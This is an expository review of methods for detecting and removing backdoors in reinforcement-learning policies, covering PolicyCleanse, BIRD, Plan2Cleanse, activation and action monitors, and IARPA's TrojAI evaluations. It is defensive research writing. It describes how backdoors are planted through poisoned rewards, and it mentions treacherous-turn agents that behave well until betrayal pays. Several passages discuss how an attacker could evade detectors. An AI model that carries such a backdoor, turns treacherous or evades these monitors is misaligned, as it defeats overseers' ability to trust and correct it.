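BackdooRL, a 2021 attack on two-player games, makes a simulated humanoid or four-legged "ant" lose after its opponent performs a certain sequence of moves, typically 25 steps long. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) searches for the sequence by training an opponent whose reward is the negative of the suspect policy's reward.

This opponent moves for 10 steps in the humanoid games or 40 in the ant game, then stands still for 50 steps while the defender records the suspect policy's performance. The pause helps because a triggered policy keeps failing even when its opponent does nothing. In the humanoid games, the defender counts a fall as a detection. In the ant game, the loss must exceed the usual loss against a motionless opponent by about four standard deviations.

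The defender needs a simulator and the policy's rewards, but not its weights. In three of the four games, one search per policy exposed about 80% of the backdoored policies, and three searches from different random starting conditions exposed all of them. Backdoors that made the policy stand still or act at random, instead of losing quickly, were harder to find. The lowest success rate was 11.6% per search, in the ant game. If searches succeed independently at that rate, the defender needs 38 for a 99% chance of finding the backdoor.

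The method found no triggers in 50 clean policies per game, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. But the clean policies were trained by reinforcement learning, while the backdoored ones were trained to imitate recorded play. In the sumo game, the backdoored humanoids were so sensitive that even an untrained opponent could trigger them. A clean policy trained by imitation might be sensitive too, and the trial doesn't show how often the method would flag one.

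Guo and colleagues also tried to evade their own method by making the triggered policy fail more slowly. The evasion worked in all four games, but it made the attack at least 19.6% less effective, and in three games the triggered policy failed barely more often than one without a backdoor. The test used one policy per game and assumed that the attacker wants the policy to lose. If an attack left the policy's reward intact, as the thief's might, this search would have no drop in reward to guide it.

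### Searching with the policy's own value network

Many training methods produce both a policy and a value network that estimates the future reward from each state. If an attacker planted the backdoor by giving high rewards for the target action, the value network learns to predict high rewards whenever the trigger appears. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced a detector based on this side effect.

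The defender searches for a small, compact change to the observations that raises the network's estimates, then applies it at every step and measures the policy's actual reward. A clean policy should do about as well as before, or better. If the reward drops by at least 90% of the largest possible difference in that environment, the defender flags the policy.

The trial tested the detector BIRD on nine combinations of attack and game, each with five clean and five backdoored policies. It measured performance by F1, which is 1 at best and falls with missed backdoors and false alarms. BIRD scored 1 on one of the cooperative games. It scored 0.909 on the Atari game Qbert, which means it found all five backdoors and wrongly flagged one clean policy. On the two-player game You Shall Not Pass, it scored 0.667, which a detector could also achieve by flagging all ten policies.

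An attacker can also remove the signal by leaving out the value network, which a policy doesn't need in order to run, or by attaching a clean one, as Chen and colleagues discuss. SleeperNets removes the signal as a side effect. Its altered rewards make every triggered state worth about 1, even where normal states are worth 99, so the trigger lowers the value network's estimate instead of raising it.

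### Detection as a planning problem

*Plan2Cleanse*, from May 2026, uses a tree search like those in game-playing programs instead of a trained opponent. The root of the tree is a state of the simulated game, and each branch is a move the attacker might make, to which the suspect policy responds. The search scores each branch by how much reward the policy loses and mostly explores branches that have scored well.

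A robot's moves are continuous, so the search has infinitely many branches. It sometimes tries a completely random move, and otherwise samples from the region closer to the best move so far than to any other move it has tried. At the end, the defender replays the best sequences to check that they reliably cause the failure.

The table shows how often a search of up to 1,000 episodes found a trigger. In the mobile-network task, a compromised phone sends a pattern of signals that makes the controller cut off other users.

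| Task | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Mobile network, backdoor responds almost always | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Mobile network, backdoor responds sometimes | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Mobile network, backdoor responds rarely | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

In the ant game, the trained opponent did no better than random moves, perhaps because an ant has so few ways to move that they often produce the trigger by chance. The tree search did much better there and was faster. In the humanoid game, it needed an average of 46 simulated steps per trigger, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse. The tree search found no triggers in policies without backdoors.

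The search can still miss rare triggers, and a trigger that contains a digital signature would defeat any efficient search. *Plan2Cleanse* includes no test against an attacker who adapts to the search. Such an attacker could, for example, delay the harm, since the search looks only 10 steps ahead in the humanoid game and 60 in the ant game.

For triggers in images, the method divides each game frame into 49 cells, paints over one cell at a time and checks whether the policy's action changes. It counts only the frames in which painting over exactly one cell changes the action. That cell contained the trigger in 70% to 94% of those frames. The method works only if the trigger is already on the screen, so it cannot find a dormant backdoor.

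The vote counts were also small. For a square patch, 14 of 15 votes went to the right cell, but those 14 votes were only 1.4% of the 1,000 frames tested. On a clean policy, one cell received 9 of 18 votes, which *Plan2Cleanse* treats as no detection because 9 is under 1% of the frames.

### Reading the network's activations

Vyas and colleagues look for signs of the trigger inside the network while it runs. Their test policy crosses a grid with randomly placed lava, and the trigger is a cross-shaped group of lava squares. The defender needs the policy's weights and a trigger-free environment.

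The defender runs 10,000 clean episodes and records the normal activation range of each of 64 neurons, from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. In later episodes, the detector counts activations outside these ranges and raises an alarm if there are too many. It caught 92% of episodes with a trigger and raised false alarms in 3% of those without.

Even a 3% false-alarm rate is a problem when triggers are rare. If the trigger appears in one episode in a thousand, the detector raises about 33 false alarms for every real trigger it catches.

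The rates may also be optimistic. Vyas and colleagues tried nine ways of setting the ranges, each with 80 alarm thresholds, and report the best result. A defender who has never seen the trigger would not know which combination to choose. They trained only one backdoored policy, and they do not report how the detector responds when a policy without a backdoor encounters the cross. The cross rarely appears in clean runs, so it might cause unusual activations in any network. They also did not test the detector against an attacker who trains the policy to keep its activations within the normal ranges.

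### Watching the policy's actions

*BehaviorGuard*, also from May 2026, watches only the probabilities that the policy gives to its actions. Let pₖ be the current probability of action k, and let μₖ and σₖ be its mean and standard deviation in clean runs. The drift score for one step is

½ Σ ((pₖ − μₖ)/σₖ)²

Suppose a policy has two actions, each with a mean probability of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so the average score in clean runs is 1. If a trigger pushes one probability to 0.95 and the other to 0.05, the score is about 5. The detector combines the average drift over a run with the share of steps whose scores are rare in clean runs. It raises an alarm if the result exceeds the 95th percentile for clean runs, so about 5% of clean runs will cause a false alarm.

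The detector's AUC, the probability that it scores a random triggered run higher than a random clean one, was above 0.90 in four Atari games. In three competitive games, it caught between 88% and 92% of triggered runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only with an extra statistic that tracks how abruptly the drift changes. Without that statistic, it caught only about half, because an opponent's behaviour also makes a clean policy's actions vary.

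*BehaviorGuard* also reports that backdoored policies drift even when the trigger is absent. To use this drift to find a dormant backdoor, a defender would need runs from a policy known to be clean, and a defender who can only download the finished policy may not have one. The suspect policy's own trigger-free runs can serve as a baseline only for detecting when the trigger appears. The paper leaves attackers who deliberately minimise drift to future work.

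### TrojAI's four environments

In most of these trials, the same people built the detector and the backdoors. In the TrojAI programme of IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, evaluators planted the backdoors, and other teams submitted detectors to run on models those teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results, including those from four environments for control policies.

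In LavaWorld, an agent must reach a goal by crossing a line of lava at its one safe square. The agent sees a 7 × 7 section of the grid as numbers, and the trigger changes every number o to ao + b, where a and b are fixed. Normally, the agent earns a reward only for reaching the goal. When the trigger was present during training, the evaluators rewarded the agent for walking into lava instead.

Randomized LavaWorld scatters the lava, so the trigger can be a pattern that sometimes occurs by chance. As in the activation study, it is a cross of lava squares. Once the agent has seen the cross, stepping into it is the only way to earn a reward for the rest of the episode.

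In Colorful Memory, the agent sees an object in a room, walks down a corridor and must turn toward the matching object at a junction. The walls have random colours, and a certain pattern of colours reverses the reward so that the agent learns to choose the wrong object. The agent can no longer see the pattern when it reaches the objects, so it needs a policy with memory to remember both the pattern and the first object.

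The modified Safety Gymnasium is closer to real robotics. A wheeled robot uses simulated lidar to drive toward a green target and avoid a red obstacle while other objects wander around it.

The evaluators planted these backdoors with ordinary data poisoning, but had to find a suitable mix of clean and poisoned training for each one. They also explored multi-agent backdoors and treacherous turns, in which an agent behaves well until betrayal becomes worthwhile. Reese and colleagues describe both sets of results as mixed.

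### How TrojAI's detectors scored

The table shows the average scores in the three rounds that Reese and colleagues analyse.

| Round | Models | Detectors included | Mean AUC | Mean cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized LavaWorld, August 2023 | 296 | 19 | 0.989 | 0.300 |
| Colorful Memory, September 2024 | 48 | 17 | 0.947 | 0.391 |
| Safety Gymnasium, October 2024 | 80 | 8 | 0.950 | 0.294 |

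These averages exclude detectors that fell below a set standard, so they overstate how well a typical entry did. They are still far above the October 2024 results for instruction-following language models, where the AUC was below 0.6.

A detector can have a high AUC and still give indecisive scores to individual policies. In the LavaWorld round, one team's detectors had an average AUC of 0.999, which means they ranked backdoored models above clean ones almost perfectly. Their cross-entropy, which measures how much probability a detector gives to the right answer, was 0.448. A perfect detector would score 0, and one that always answers 50% would score 0.69. A cross-entropy of 0.448 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 64%.

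Some of these detectors also need labelled examples, which someone who downloads a single policy doesn't have. Vyas and colleagues describe a TrojAI entry that measures how strongly each part of an observation affects the network's estimate of an action's advantage. It classifies the agent from these measurements, after training on agents labelled as clean or backdoored. For a new robot task, the defender would have to train many policies of both kinds, which takes far more work than training one replacement.

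Detectors were often less accurate on better policies. In Colorful Memory, they were right about 85% of the models with high clean scores and 95% of the others. Accuracy was also lower for models whose backdoor always worked. Twelve of the 17 detectors misclassified one of the 48 models. The pattern was similar in Safety Gymnasium, where accuracy was 84% for the most successful models and 94% for the rest.

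### Flaws that nobody planted

Across all its rounds, which mostly concerned images, text and malware, TrojAI compared two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running it. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has reference models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to an input that sets off the backdoor. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably more successful, especially for larger models, but it needs much more computation.

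Trigger inversion can also find weaknesses that no attacker planted, which Reese and colleagues call natural Trojans. For example, an image classifier may learn to recognise cows partly by the grass behind them, and someone could exploit that shortcut as they would a planted trigger.

A successful search therefore doesn't prove sabotage, and neither does a low robust value. Knowing how often the same search succeeds on honestly trained policies would help a user decide whether to trust the supplier.

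### Removing what a detector finds

Further training in a clean environment does little to remove a backdoor, because the trigger never appears there and so the training doesn't correct the policy's response to it. In the BIRD trial, backdoored Breakout policies scored 298 without the trigger and 8 with it. After more clean training, they scored only 11 with the trigger.

BIRD instead zeroes the 10 to 30 neurons that respond most strongly to the reconstructed trigger. It then retrains the policy with that trigger present, using a penalty to keep its clean behaviour close to the original. This raised the Breakout score under the real trigger to 269. In Qbert, retraining without zeroing the neurons left the triggered score at zero, while the full method raised it to 12,694. Chen and colleagues explain that the reconstructed trigger rarely matches the real one exactly but activates many of the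 same neurons.

The two methods from 2026 leave the network unchanged and override its actions. When an opponent's move resembles a known trigger, *Plan2Cleanse* simulates a few steps ahead and picks the action with the best result. The humanoid's win rate under the trigger rose from 34.7% to 53.3%, while a policy without a backdoor won 47.0%. Planning ahead in an accurate simulator can improve almost any policy, so the policy without a backdoor should also have been tested with planning. In the ant game, the win rate reached only 31.3%, compared with 40.3% after retraining with PolicyCleanse.

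After five consecutive steps of high drift, *BehaviorGuard* replaces the policy's action half the time with the most common action at the same time step in clean runs. This replacement doesn't depend on the current state, which could be dangerous for a robot that reaches a corner later than usual.

The method nevertheless raised the Breakout score with the trigger present from 33 to 518. The guarded policy scored only 465 without the trigger. A trigger should not improve play, so something other than removing the backdoor must have contributed.

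The scores that *BehaviorGuard* lists for older methods appear to be adjusted copies of published results rather than new measurements. In the BIRD trial, the method closed 90% of the gap between the triggered and clean scores in Breakout. *BehaviorGuard* lists a score of 404.0 for BIRD in that game, which is 90% of the way from its own triggered score of 33.1 to its clean score of 445.3. The same rescaling reproduces, to within rounding, its triggered scores for BIRD and for subspace projection in Space Invaders and Seaquest.

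Another competitor, SHINE, reconstructs the trigger and retrains the policy. It scores well in the same table, but *Plan2Cleanse* reports that SHINE's published results could not be reproduced, even after a message to its first author. Subspace projection kept 94% of the clean Breakout score in *Plan2Cleanse*'s trial but 48% in BIRD's.

Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor is still an unsolved problem. Treatment can weaken the backdoor, but the defender cannot be certain that none of it remains.

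### What these methods could do against a dynamics trigger

There are no published results for any of the detectors, from PolicyCleanse to BehaviorGuard, against a trigger that changes only the transition probabilities. In TrojAI's three grid worlds, the trigger also reaches the policy through its observations. The programme's definition of a poisoned environment allows altered transitions, but Reese and colleagues note that changing the reward was often sufficient.

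Tree search is the easiest method to adapt. The attacker's branches would be disturbances to the motors or surroundings instead of an opponent's moves, and the defender would have to list the disturbances an attacker could produce. The defender could then search for damaging disturbances in systems too large for the robust-value calculation, but might not find the worst one.

However, the scoring rule would need to change. The search currently keeps the worst result it has seen on each branch, which is misleading when outcomes are random. Even without a trigger, the robot on the risky route falls into the trap on 10% of its trips. It has a 99.5% chance of falling at least once in 50 simulated trips, so the search would give the undisturbed system the worst possible score. Averaging about a hundred replays of each disturbance would usually distinguish the nominal value of 9.8 from the triggered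 value of 5.4.

A learned opponent could be adapted similarly by letting it choose disturbances. BIRD could not be adapted this way because it searches for a false observation, and a dynamics trigger does not use one. A policy designed for a dynamics trigger may also come with an uncorrupted value network, since the attacker does not need to poison any rewards.

Activation and action monitors could detect a dynamics trigger only indirectly. In a policy without memory, the activations and action probabilities depend only on the current observation, which is accurate even when the trigger is active. At the fork, the risky-route robot therefore has the same activations and action probabilities whether the trap probability is 0.1 or 0.3. A monitor might detect that the robot is spending more time in unusual states, but this is less direct evidence than the transitions.

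BehaviorGuard's correction would not help this robot either, since the most common action in its clean runs is to take the risky route. Weight analysis could be trained to recognise policies designed for dynamics triggers only if their weights differed from those of policies designed without them, and a preference for the risky route need not produce any difference.
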